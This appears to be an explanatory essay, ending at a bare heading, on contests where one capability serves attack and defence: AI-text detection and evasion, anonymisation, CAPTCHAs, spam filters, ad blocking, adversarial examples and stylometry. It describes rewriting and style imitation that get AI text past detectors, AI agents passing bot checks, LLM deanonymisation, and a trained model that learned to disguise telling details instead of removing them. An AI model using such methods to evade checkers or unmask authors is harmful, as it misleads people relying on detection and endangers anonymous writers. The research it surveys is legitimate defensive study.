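# When one AI capability serves attack and defence symmetrically

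## What it means for attack and defence to share a capability

An AI capability is dual-use when it helps both the people trying to break a protection and the people trying to keep it. Computer security has had such tools for decades. A program that finds flaws in software is as useful to an intruder as to the engineer who maintains the software. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, raise the same problem for written text. A model that can work out who wrote an anonymous post can also reword the post so that another model cannot identify the author. Models can also write essays that pass as a student's own, and other models are used to detect them.

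A *contest* is a repeated conflict in which one side's success is the other side's failure. The *attacker* tries to break a protection and the *defender* tries to keep it. The labels are morally neutral. Police who try to identify a blackmailer from his writing style are attackers, because they are trying to break his anonymity.

*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) argues that AI is largely neutral between attack and defence, and that the same system can favour attack in one field and defence in another. It adds that attack often has an initial advantage, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than guarding everything. If the capability is neutral, something else has to decide each contest, and one possibility is how the two sides share it.

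### The same skill, or two skills from one source

Attack and defence sometimes need exactly the same capability. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes an Anthropic model that had found unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic had not trained the model for this. The ability came with general gains in coding, reasoning and unsupervised work, which made the model better at both repairing flaws and exploiting them. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) says that defensive and offensive work "often rely on the same underlying knowledge and techniques".

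Attackers and defenders do not share every step. Both have to find the software flaw, but then a maintainer writes a repair and an intruder writes an exploit, which is code that turns the flaw into access or damage. A model can be good at one and bad at the other. Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Given flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, it produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. In a rerun of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181. Defenders had an edge until Mythos Preview closed this gap between fixing and exploiting flaws.

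Once the gap has closed, the remaining control is over who may use the skill and for what. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on one underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine must apply to use Mythos.

In the contests over text, the two sides usually need opposite skills, because one recognises something in a text and the other removes it. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a commenter who walked by to see "this left shark thing" live after final exams. The comment names no place, yet a well-read person or a language model can infer that its writer lived in Glendale, which hosted the 2015 Super Bowl, where the shark appeared in the halftime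 show. The paper's method uses such inferences to protect the writer. One model guesses personal facts from the text, a second rewrites whatever gave them away, and the two steps repeat. After three rounds, the first model's accuracy fell from 66.3% to 45.3%.

A single model can learn both to attack and to defend. In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) trained one small model to rewrite a text, to attack its own rewrite by guessing facts such as the writer's age and job, and to judge whether the meaning survived. On invented profiles, the most protective setting cut an outside model's accuracy at guessing such facts from 62% to 19.5%, but the score for preserved meaning also fell sharply, from 1 to 0.42. Dipper, a general-purpose rewording program that does not target clues to personal facts, cut the accuracy only to 53.8%. Rewording alone therefore does very little, and the protection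 comes from knowing which clues an attacker uses. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh warn that their anonymiser could also be used to infer personal facts, though it would be weaker at this than models already open to the public.

One of their side experiments shows a limit to this symmetry. When they rewarded the model only for making its practice opponent guess wrongly, it learned to disguise the telling details instead of deleting them. On the harder texts, a stronger opponent then recovered 43% of the facts, against 38% with the full method. A model that has learned to hide details from one opponent may therefore fail to hide them from a better one.

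### Three contests over text

Four terms recur in these contests. *Rewriting*, or paraphrasing, changes the wording of a text while keeping its meaning. *Authorship linking* means naming the author of a text, or deciding that two texts or accounts belong to the same person. *Anonymisation* alters a text so that nobody can infer its author or facts about the author. A *watermark* is a statistical signal that an AI company places in the text its model generates. A detector, usually using a secret key, can test for this signal.

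| Contest | What is at stake | Defender | Attacker | Who uses rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship linking against anonymisation | The author's anonymity | The author | Whoever tries to identify the author | The defender |
| Watermarking against removal | The signal in the generated text | The AI company and those relying on the signal | Whoever strips the signal out | The attacker |
| AI-text detection against evasion | The ability to tell machine text from human text | The teacher, editor or platform that checks | Whoever passes AI text off as human | The attacker |

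In the last column, the same operation, often the same program, preserves a protection in one row and breaks it in the other two. Two papers on authorship obfuscation, the disguising of a writer's style, show both uses. *A Girl Has A Name* (2020) introduces obfuscation as "a protective countermeasure". *Authorship Obfuscation in Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detection* (Macko, Moro and colleagues, 2024) tests ten obfuscation methods against 37 detectors of AI text in 11 languages. Every method could get AI text past detection in every language, although some left it unreadable.

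Style imitation also serves both attack and defence. In *Who Can You Hide Behind?* (Ameen, Rafat and Islam, 2026), Google's Gemini rewrote 991 AI-generated answers, each in the style of one of 55 named authors. The median score from QuillBot's commercial detector fell from 100% to 0%, though the average stayed above 50% for six of the authors, including Fareed Zakaria and Brian Greene. The study used only one detector and did not measure whether the rewrites preserved the meaning, and the rewrites were about four times as long as the originals. It also had no plain rewrite for comparison, so it cannot separate the effect of imitation from the effect of rewriting in general.

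Each side can also present itself as the defender. *AuthorMist* (2025), which describes a tool for evading detectors, treats detection as the threat and the writer's privacy as what needs protection, because a detector may unfairly flag people who wrote with AI's help. This argument has some merit. But if the roles change with the speaker, nobody can say who is winning, so it is better to fix them once per contest, as in the table. The claim that better rewriting favours attackers is then true for watermarks but false for anonymity, so it can't be judged without naming the contest.

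### How to score a detector

Suppose a school receives 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI. A detector flags 80 of the AI essays and 18 of the 900 human ones. Its *true-positive rate*, or recall, is the share of target cases it flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Its *false-positive rate* is the share of non-target cases it flags, here 18 of 900, or 2%. Its *precision* is the share of its flags that are correct, here 80 of 98, or about 82%.

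Now suppose AI wrote only 10 of the 1,000 essays. The same detector finds 8 of them and wrongly flags about 20 human-written ones, so its precision drops to about 29%. The detector is as good as before, but most of the students it flags are now innocent. A precision figure means little unless the reader knows how common the target cases were.

Detectors usually give each case a score, and the user picks the threshold above which cases are flagged. *AUROC* summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three AI essays score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two human essays score 0.6 and 0.2. The AI essay scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one AI essay and one human essay, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

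Very different detectors can have the same AUROC. Suppose one detector gives half of all AI essays higher scores than any human essay gets, and scores the other half just as it scores human essays. A second gives half of all human essays lower scores than any AI essay gets, and cannot tell the rest from AI essays. Both have an AUROC of 0.75. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, the first catches about half of AI essays and the second catches 2%. A school that must avoid false accusations should care about these catch rates and hardly at all about the AUROC.

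A high score can also help the attacker, when the attacker is using the detector. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), language models matched pseudonymous accounts belonging to the same person with up to 68% recall at 90% precision, while the best older method had almost no recall.

### A writer and a checker

The measures describe how a detector performs on a fixed set of texts. In a contest the set changes, because people choose what to submit based on what the detector catches. A simple game shows how this happens.

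A writer either writes the text themselves, for a payoff of 0, or submits AI text that a program has rewritten. The writer gains 5 if the AI text passes and loses 5 if the checker catches it. The checker can use a free check, which misses rewritten text, or a deep check, which catches it but lowers the checker's payoff by 2. The checker loses 5 for each miss. Each cell below lists the writer's payoff first, then the checker's.

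| | Free check | Deep check |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the text | 0, 0 | 0, −2 |
| Submits rewritten AI text | 5, −5 | −5, −2 |

A side's *best response* is the choice that serves it best, given what the other side is doing. An *equilibrium* is a pair of choices from which neither side gains by changing alone. This game has no equilibrium in fixed choices. If the writer submits AI text and the checker uses the free check, the checker does better to switch to the deep one. The writer then does better to write the text without AI. Once the writer does that, the deep check only lowers the checker's payoff by 2, so the checker returns to the free check, and the writer does better to submit AI text again.

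The game has an equilibrium in which each side chooses at random with fixed probabilities. If the checker runs the deep check on a random share *q* of texts, submitting AI text gives the writer an average payoff of 5(1 − *q*) − 5*q* = 5 − 10*q*, which equals the 0 from honest writing when *q* is one half. If a share *p* of writers submit AI text, the checker loses an average of 5*p* per text to misses with the free check and 2 per text with the deep check, so the losses are equal when *p* is 0.4. In equilibrium, 40% of writers submit AI text, half of all texts get the deep check, and a fifth of all texts are undetected AI text.

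Each side's payoffs determined the other side's behaviour. The writer and checker are playing a version of the *inspection game*, the standard model of police and offenders, and this is the game's best-known oddity. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes it as the central paradox of law enforcement that, in equilibrium, harsher penalties do not reduce crime. If the writer's loss rises from 5 to 20, 40% still submit AI text. The checker does deep checks on only a fifth of texts instead of half, so undetected AI text rises from 20% of all texts to 32%.

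The paradox depends on who receives the fine. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) analyses a version in which the inspector collects it, which makes inspecting more attractive. If a checker earned 5 for each catch, the share of AI text would fall to 20%, and a larger fine would lower it further. But schools and publishers mostly earn nothing from a catch.

Real deep checks miss some AI text. If the check has a true-positive rate *c* and costs *k*, then in a mixed equilibrium, if one exists, the share of AI text is *k*/(5*c*) and the share of texts that get the deep check is 1/(2*c*).

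| Deep check | Writers submitting AI text | Texts that get the deep check | AI text that slips through, as a share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches all, costs 2 | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Catches 80%, costs 2 | 50% | 62.5% | 25% |
| Catches 80%, costs 1 | 25% | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Catches 45%, costs 2 | 100% | 100% | 55% |
| Catches 30%, costs 2 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

An imperfect check can work better than a perfect one at twice the price, because the share of AI text depends on the check's cost divided by its catch rate. Detector research mostly reports accuracy, but price matters just as much. However, if the fine equals the profit and the deep check catches less than half of AI text, submitting it is worthwhile even for a writer who is certain to face that check, so everybody does. Kolokoltsov and colleagues state the general condition for deterring AI text, which is that the expected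 fine must exceed the expected profit. Proofs from 2023 and 2024 about the limits of detection matter because they bear on whether a checker can reach the catch rate needed for deterrence.

False alarms increase the share of AI text. Suppose the otherwise perfect deep check flags one honest text in ten, and each false alarm reduces the writer's payoff and the checker's payoff by 5. Honest writing becomes slightly risky and checking slightly less rewarding, so the share of AI text rises from 40% to about 45%.

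All of this assumes that neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. In a *leader-follower game*, or Stackelberg game, one side commits first and the other responds knowing that choice. Suppose the checker credibly announces that it will deep-check slightly more than half of all texts. Submitting AI text now brings a loss on average, so writers do their own writing, and the checker loses about 1 per text instead of 2 in the equilibrium. Penalties also become effective again. With a loss of 20 for the writer, deep checks on just over a fifth of texts are enough. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses a version in which the inspector has a limited number of visits, and shows that if the inspector can commit to a randomised plan, the other side acts legally for as long as any inspections remain.

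The leader benefits from committing to a *probability*. If the checker had committed to the free check, every writer would have submitted AI text. Defenders in the text contests often make this worse kind of commitment, to something fixed and visible. An anonymous author's post stays online, where later and stronger models can study it. A public detector will score as many drafts as an evader sends. Such exposure invites an *adaptive attack*, which is designed or trained against the particular defence it faces.

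### Steady rates, cycles, victory and exit

A contest can settle into a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides stay active at steady rates. In *Arms races between and within species*, the biologists Dawkins and Krebs, thinking of predators and cuckoos, list this among four endings: both sides may reach a mutual local optimum, one side may reach its optimum and thereby prevent the other from reaching its own, one may drive the other to extinction, or the two may cycle endlessly.

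The last two rows of the table give two of these. When the deep check catches 45% of AI text, the writer has won, but the checker still runs it on everything because catching some AI text is worth the cost of 2. When it catches 30%, the checker does better to stop running it and leave the contest. Writers can leave too, because the share of AI text falls towards zero as the cost of a perfect check does. Reported cases don't show which side has left, since a school that has given up checking and a school where nobody cheats both report none.

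The same payoffs lead to cycles in Ishikawa and Fontanari's model, which replaces calculating players with large populations whose members copy whoever is doing better. With the writer's and checker's numbers, AI text spreads whenever fewer than half of texts get the deep check, and deep checks spread whenever more than 40% of texts are AI-written. The shares of AI text and deep checks then circle the equilibrium for ever without reaching it.

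In small populations, chance eventually pushes the system off its cycle until one choice dies out on each side, so the penalty matters again. High penalties and penalties barely above the gain both tend to end with no offenders left, while those in between do worst. Ishikawa and Fontanari treat this as the resolution of the paradox. It holds for pure imitators, who can never take up a choice that nobody around them is making. But a rewriting program that has gone out of fashion can still be downloaded, and one curious student can bring it back into use.

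## Spam, CAPTCHAs, ad blocking and adversarial examples, 2004 to 2020

Computer security had contests like these long before the one over AI text, and four have run long enough to show where they can end. The contest over spam has settled into a steady state. Websites have largely given up on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep automated visitors out. Ad blockers and publishers are still countering each other, with no resolution. People who alter images to fool classifiers have kept their lead over defenders.

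### Spam

Many spam filters of the early 2000s used naive Bayes, a method that weights each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in ordinary mail. The filter adds up the weights and flags the message if the total passes a threshold. Spammers soon learned to pad their messages with words common in ordinary mail, which lower the total.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models a spammer who weighs the cost of changing a message against the gain from getting it delivered. The spammer's best response is to find the lowest-cost set of changes that gets the message past the filter, and to make them only if they cost less than the gain. Suppose a message scores 6 points over the filter's threshold, each innocent word added lowers the score by half a point and costs 1, and a delivered message is worth 20. The spammer needs 12 words, at a cost of 12,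 so he adds them. A message 15 points over would need 30 words, which cost more than the 20 gained, so he leaves it unchanged and the filter catches it.

Dalvi and colleagues tested spam filters on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages, and it missed all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each. The researchers then built a filter to detect disguised spam. For each message, it identifies the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into that exact text and adds up their probabilities. This filter missed 93 of the messages with added words. It also made no false alarms, while the ordinary filter had made two. A spammer who disguises everything he can rarely sends openly spammy mail, so a message that looks openly spammy is more likely to be legitimate. Synonym swaps were harder to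 counter. The ordinary filter missed 408 of the messages altered this way, and the new one missed 164.

The figure of 93 comes from a test in which the spammer was still working against the old filter. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the game never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's average payoff ended up alternating between two values. The innocent words that the spammer added in one round became signs of spam in the next, so he dropped them. Once they stopped appearing in spam, the filter no longer counted them as signs of it, and he could use them again.

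Tactics can cycle like this while the business behind them stays much the same. The reason is financial, and *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) provided the first proper published measurement of how often spam leads to a sale. The researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam on its operators' orders. They ran eight of the machines that relayed those orders and replaced the links in the messages, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. They counted a visitor who went to the checkout as a sale.

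Over 26 days the hijacked computers tried to send 347.6 million pharmacy messages, and mail servers accepted roughly 82.7 million of them. The copied shop had 10,522 visits. Only 28 visitors tried to buy something, about one for every 12 million messages sent, and their attempted purchases totalled about $2,700. Filters blocked many of the messages. In the researchers' test accounts, Gmail let about 7 in every 100,000 into the inbox, Yahoo fewer than 2, and Hotmail none.

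The spammer's average profit on a message is

*f* × *s* × *m* − *c*

where *f* is the share of messages that filters let through, *s* is the number of sales per message let through, *m* is the profit on a sale and *c* is the cost of sending one message. A better filter lowers *f*, and the spammer's income falls in proportion. But sending stays worthwhile until *f* drops below *c*/(*s* × *m*), and until then the best response is to send as much as possible.

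Whether a filter reaches that point depends on *c*. The average purchase was almost $100, and Kanich and colleagues think the spammer probably shared the revenue with the pharmacy's operators. If he kept half, he earned about $4 per million messages. Renting a botnet to send them cost a little under $80 per million, so anyone paying that price would have lost heavily, and delivery would have had to be 20 times cheaper to break even. Because the campaign continued anyway, Kanich and colleagues infer that Storm's owners were probably running it themselves, at a cost of roughly the wages of two or three good programmers, with each additional million messages costing them almost nothing.

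On these figures, filters had made spam unprofitable for anyone without a botnet and only modestly profitable for botnet owners. Kanich and colleagues estimate the owners' share at perhaps $1.75 million a year. Filters could still end the business by pushing that sum below the programmers' wages, but any smaller improvement would only reduce the owners' income. The estimate is shaky because it rests on 28 sales in one campaign and on the researchers' guess that they were seeing about 1.5% of the network. But the gap between $4 and $80 is large enough to remain even if the figures are well off.

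Filter operators also have a reason to let some spam through. Dalvi and colleagues set the harm of discarding a legitimate message at 10, 100 or 1,000 times the harm of letting a spam message through. As the penalty rose from 10 to 1,000, the ordinary filter's misses on undisguised spam rose from 94 to 165. The filter was working as intended, because losing a job offer is much worse than receiving an advert for pills.

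So both sides stay active, and neither gains much by doing more. Of the four endings that Dawkins and Krebs list, this is the mutual optimum, with some cycling of tactics. The balance has lasted. The security company Kaspersky classified about 47% of the world's email in 2024 as spam, yet most people see very little of it. Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of the spam sent to its users.

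### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a test that a website uses to decide whether a visitor is a person or a program. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining CAPTCHA*, describes its premise as economic, in that the task should take little effort for a human and a lot of resources for software. The earliest CAPTCHAs asked visitors to type out distorted letters. By 2014 automated tools could read these with over 99% accuracy, and websites moved on to picture grids, sliders and small games.

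In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of types then in use and compared the results with the best published attacks.

| Test | People's time | People's accuracy | Bots' time | Bots' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 s | 50–84% | under 1 s | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA picture grid | 15–26 s | 81% | 17.5 s | 85% |
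| hCaptcha picture puzzle | 18–32 s | 71–81% | 14.9 s | 98% |

The comparison is a little unfair to people. The bots' figures come from other researchers' papers, some of which tested older versions of the CAPTCHAs. For distorted text, the people's "accuracy" is how often participants agreed with each other, and ignoring capitalisation raises it from 65% to 85% on average. People are also faster outside a paid study. *Dazed & Confused* (2023) timed real users of reCAPTCHA v2, Google's puzzle-based version, and found a mean of 10.3 seconds for the pictures and 1.85 seconds for ticking the box. Even so, it's hard to find a test in the table that software fails and people pass.

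Spammers can buy solved CAPTCHAs instead of building software to solve them. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) tested seven commercial services that sell solutions, some apparently using human workers. All seven passed reCAPTCHA v2 in every one of 100 trials. Their prices run from 10 cents to $5 per thousand, so the most expensive solution costs half a cent. If an honest visitor takes 10.3 seconds to solve a CAPTCHA, that time is worth about four cents at a wage of $15 an hour. The test now costs the visitor more than the bot, although it was meant to be easy for people and hard for bots.

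At 10 cents per thousand, solving a million CAPTCHAs costs $100, but the Storm botnet's pharmacy campaign took in less than $8 per million messages. Requiring a CAPTCHA for every message would have made that campaign unprofitable even if the bots had solved every one. Websites mostly use CAPTCHAs to protect something worth more than sending one email, such as opening an account, and such a small cost deters few people there.

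General-purpose AI models have been slower to catch up than these services, and the evidence on them is mixed. Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, tested eight models on ten kinds of simulated puzzle. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% of them on plain pages, and four of the models read distorted text perfectly. For eight kinds of puzzle, the benchmark could also check how a model had worked, for example whether it had dragged a slider in a plausible way. With this check, Claude Opus 4.6's score on those eight kinds fell from 88% to 24%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 45%. Newer models have since replaced both.

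Schneier's *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (September 2026) quotes an account of a Claude model, strong enough that Anthropic restricts access to it, failing to pick the odd shape out of a set and going over the same images until the challenge expired. That is one incident, and a specialised solver can do better. Salman and Bicakci (2026), in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, built one that identifies reCAPTCHA pictures with 85% accuracy and learns from each puzzle it meets. When they altered the pictures to defeat its fast recogniser, the recogniser's accuracy fell to 0%, then rose to 65% after retraining on labels from a slower model that the alterations had barely affected. In a simulated year with new alterations every month, the solver recovered each time. Changing the puzzles therefore protects a website for a while, though perhaps not for long.

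Puzzles also drive away customers. In a follow-up study by Searles and colleagues, 30% of the people who started a paid task of solving CAPTCHAs quit before finishing. Because the puzzles annoyed human visitors and still let in many bots, most websites have stopped relying on them. Ousat and colleagues examined the landing pages of about 350,000 popular websites and found bot checks from the four main services on 35,786 of them. Two thirds of those sites used reCAPTCHA v3, which shows no puzzle. It monitors the browser and the visitor's behaviour and gives the visit a score between 0 and 1. A site usually lets the visitor through if the score is above 0.5.

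The solver services had an average success rate of 23% against v3, and three of the seven never passed. These services sell answers to puzzles, whereas v3 scores the visit itself. AI agents that browse the web also failed until Ousat and colleagues ran them in a browser with an established Google account. Agents that v3 had rejected in all 20 trials then passed in at least 18. The score had depended on whether the visitor had a history as an ordinary customer, which an attacker can obtain.

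Defenders have mostly stopped using puzzles, and only about 28% of the sites with a bot check in the 2026 survey still used reCAPTCHA v2 or hCaptcha. The contest has therefore moved to identity, where the evidence so far is no better for the defender. A CAPTCHA also can't tell whether a program is acting for a real person, though a program may now be booking a hotel room on someone's behalf. Luis A. (2026), in *Cloudflare, Chrome, Firefox y Edge acabarán con los CAPTCHAs*, reports that Cloudflare and the makers of those browsers plan an open standard that would let visitors show that a visit isn't malicious without giving up privacy. It is unclear whether such a standard can keep out attackers with real accounts.

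### Ad blocking

In ad blocking, the reader is the defender and the publisher trying to show ads is the attacker. Most blockers use filter lists that volunteers maintain. Each entry names a web address that serves ads or a part of a page that holds one, and the blocker removes whatever matches. Publishers respond by moving or disguising the ads, or by running a script that detects the blocker and withholds the page. The volunteers then update the lists.

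Storey, Reisman and colleagues argued in *The Future of Ad Blocking* (2017) that the contest between ad blockers and publishers need not go on forever, because readers have two lasting advantages. One is that the blocker runs as part of the browser and has more power over a page than the page's own scripts do. Because the browser controls what those scripts can see, the blocker can hide from even a clever detection script, much as a rootkit (malicious software that conceals itself from the operating system) hides from antivirus programs.

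The other advantage is legal, because advertising rules require ads to be recognisable as ads, for instance by the word "Sponsored" or a standard icon. A blocker that looks at the finished page as a person does, and ignores the code underneath, should therefore find every lawful ad. An ad hidden from this *perceptual* ad blocker would also be hidden from readers, which would break the rules. Storey and colleagues built prototypes of such techniques and used them to block ads without being detected by the publishers' scripts.

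*AdVersarial* (2019), by Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, identified a gap in the legal argument. An ad blocker that looks at a page as a person does relies on an image classifier, which can be fooled by small changes to an image that a reader wouldn't notice. The altered ad is still plainly an ad to the reader, so the publisher stays within the rules. Tramèr and colleagues attacked seven ad detectors with altered ads, icons and ordinary content, and every attack worked. In one attack, an altered image in one person's Facebook post could make a blocker that examined the whole page delete someone else's post.

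The publisher also has the last move over what gets classified as an ad, contrary to what Storey and colleagues supposed. A perceptual blocker has to ship its classifier to every user, so a publisher can install a copy and adjust an ad in private for as long as it takes to pass. The blocker has to judge each page in a moment and mustn't delete real content. The browser still has the last move over what the page's scripts can see.

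The first advantage also has a weakness, because it depends on the browser acting in the reader's interest. Google makes most of its money from advertising and also makes Chrome, the most widely used browser. During 2024 and 2025 it moved Chrome to a new extension system, in which a blocker must give the browser a list of rules in advance instead of inspecting each request and deciding whether to stop it. The full version of uBlock Origin, a popular blocker, no longer runs in Chrome, although a reduced version does and Firefox still supports the full one. Google says the change improves privacy and security. Whatever its motive, a company that depends on advertising was able to restrict how ad blockers work.

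Since 2023, YouTube has refused to play videos for many viewers who use ad blockers, and volunteers keep finding ways around each change. Of the four endings, this looks most like the endless cycle. Publishers could still win if the major browsers stopped supporting blockers, but that is a commercial decision and has little to do with who has the better classifier.

### Adversarial examples

The altered ads are *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong, although a person would see no difference that matters. To make one from an image, an attacker usually computes the classifier's *gradient*, which measures how the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. The attacker then changes every pixel a little in the direction that makes the right answer less likely, and repeats both steps.

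Researchers have proposed many defences, and for some years a typical paper tested its defence against a few well-known attacks and reported that the classifier still got most images right. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the nine defences at one leading conference that claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier but offered no mathematical proof. Seven of the nine worked by spoiling the gradient. The three researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

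A defence can pass a test without being robust if it spoils the gradient that the attack follows. Suppose it rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before passing the image to the classifier. The rounding usually wipes out a tiny change to a pixel, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The standard attack finds no direction to move in and fails, and the researcher concludes that the classifier is robust. But a slightly larger change in the right direction still pushes pixels to the next level and fools the classifier. An attacker who knows about the rounding can estimate that direction by calculating the gradient as if the rounding weren't there.

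The defence had blocked one method of searching for bad inputs, but the inputs still existed. Athalye and colleagues list symptoms that should have made the researchers suspicious. For instance, an attack that may change an image without limit should always succeed, since it could replace the image with a different one. If it fails, the attack is broken, and its failure is not evidence that the defence works.

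Two of the nine defences did not spoil the gradient. Both used *adversarial training*, which means making adversarial examples during training and teaching the classifier to label them correctly. Under attack, the better known of the two still classified 47% of a standard set of small photographs correctly, which is far above zero but too low for use in a car.

After this, researchers knew that they should test their defences with adaptive attacks, and many tried. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen of the defences they examined. These came from leading conferences, and most had already undergone some adaptive testing. They chose the thirteen for teaching, so the result isn't an estimate of how many published defences fail. The 2018 figure is better evidence for that, since it covers every defence of its kind at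 one conference. The later paper gives a reason why defences kept failing. No single attack would have broken all thirteen. Each needed somebody to work out how that particular defence operated and which part of it made it resist attacks, and a standard set of tests can't replace this step.

The 2004 result had the same flaw, because the filter that missed only 93 spam messages faced a spammer who was still trying to beat its predecessor. A result against a fixed attack gives an upper limit on how well a defence works, since a real attacker can use that attack or a better one. How far below that limit the defence really performs depends on how hard anyone has tried to break it, and its author has little reason to try very hard.

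The order of moves explains much of the attackers' lead. A published defence is fixed and visible, which gives the attacker the follower's advantage in a leader-follower game. Spam filters are less exposed because their operators don't publish them and can change them daily. A mathematical proof that no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's answer also removes the attacker's advantage within that size, but researchers can prove this only for small changes.

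For now, this contest has settled with attackers near their best possible outcome and defenders kept from theirs. Defenders are still working on the problem, and adversarial training has improved since 2018, but an attacker who knows the classifier still usually wins. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported the same pattern in defences for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025).

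## Disguised writing and altered photographs, 2012 to 2022

An anonymous post, like a published defence against adversarial examples, stays fixed while other people's software improves. Photographs that people post of themselves are exposed to face recognition in the same way. In both cases the person hiding is the defender, and the attacker is whoever runs a *recogniser*, a program that matches a text or a face to a named person.

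### What a writing style gives away

Stylometry measures writing style, usually to find out who wrote something. It relies on habits that have little to do with the subject of the text. In *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives the example of "since" and "because", nearly interchangeable words that people use in different proportions. Suppose one suspect chooses "since" 60% of the time and another 40%. A text with six uses of "since" and four of "because" is 1.5² = 2.25 times as likely to come from the first suspect, if each choice is independent of the others. Evidence of that strength roughly halves a list of suspects, and narrowing 100,000 people to one takes about 17 halvings.

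A recogniser therefore combines hundreds of such habits. One widely used set, Writeprints-Static, has 557 measurements. Of these, 403 are the frequencies of function words such as "the", "of" and "if", which texts on any subject need and writers mostly choose without thinking. Another 59 count common sequences of two or three characters, and eight cover punctuation. Most of the rest count single letters, digits, symbols and parts of speech.

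Earlier methods that used only writing style had handled about 300 candidate authors. Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012) raised the number to 100,000 in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*. They removed a few posts, typically three, from a blog, treated them as anonymous and used the recogniser to match them to one of the 100,000 blogs. Its first guess was right 20% of the time, whereas a random guess would be right once in 100,000 tries. In 35% of cases the true author was among its top 20 guesses, which may be enough for an employer or a police force that can check the shortlist by other means. When the researchers let the recogniser withhold low-confidence guesses, precision rose from 20% to over 80%, and it still identified about one author in ten.

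In that test the anonymous posts came from the same blog as the named ones, but a whistleblower's only named writing may be a cooking blog. To test such cases, the researchers used Google profiles that listed more than one blog to find about 2,000 pairs by the same person. They treated one blog of each pair as anonymous and searched for the other among the rest. The first guess was right about 12% of the time, much less often than in the earlier test, but an anonymous author can't know in advance whether he would be among those identified.

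Narayanan pointed out that all the sensitive text people had already written anonymously was also at risk, because they had taken no precautions against a method that did not yet exist. For new writing, he said, changing one's style by hand seemed to be enough to defeat the recogniser.

### Disguise by hand

Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012), in *Adversarial Stylometry*, had tested this on 45 people recruited and paid online. Each supplied at least 6,500 words of earlier formal writing to train the recognisers on their style. They then wrote about 500 words describing a neighbourhood while trying to hide that style, with no advice on how. Finally, they read an extract from Cormac McCarthy's *The Road* and described a day in their own lives in the same style. The participants were generally not professional writers and knew nothing of stylometry. The whole task took about an hour.

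The disguises worked against all three recognisers that Brennan and colleagues tried. The one using the 557 measurements picked the right author out of 45 about 83% of the time on ordinary passages, but did only a little better than random guessing on disguised ones. The other two did no better than random guessing on the disguised passages. When the researchers added McCarthy to the candidates, the recognisers attributed up to 67% of the imitations to him. Most people seem to have disguised their style by writing more simply, with shorter words and sentences.

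Machine translation into another language and back worked less well. It lowered the accuracy of two of the recognisers from about 65% to about 50%, and it damaged the text. After translation through German and Japanese, a line from *The Road* about how the things you put into your head stay there for ever began "You are dead, that there always is set".

The 2012 figures overstate what disguise achieves, because the study had no control group. The recognisers' accuracy on ordinary writing was measured on passages from the same body of earlier work they had trained on, and one person's essays often share a subject. The disguised passages were all on a set topic, so part of the drop in accuracy may have come from the change of subject. *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2022) describes a new experiment in which some participants wrote about their neighbourhood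 without being asked to disguise their style. With ten candidates, the recogniser named the right author for 40% of these essays and for 20% of the essays by people who disguised their style or imitated McCarthy, compared with 10% expected by chance.

An hour's effort by an amateur roughly halves the risk, which is useful but far from anonymity. The groups were small, with 17 to 27 people in each, and the 2022 result reversed the earlier finding that imitation works better than plain disguise. Translation had improved in the meantime. Translating a text into Japanese and back now protected writers about as well as imitation did and mostly kept the meaning, but it could preserve a misspelling such as "optomistic", which may be the kind of habit that identifies a writer.

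In both experiments the recogniser had trained only on people's ordinary, undisguised writing. As with any test against an attack that does not adapt, the results may not hold against one that does.

### Recognisers that train on disguises

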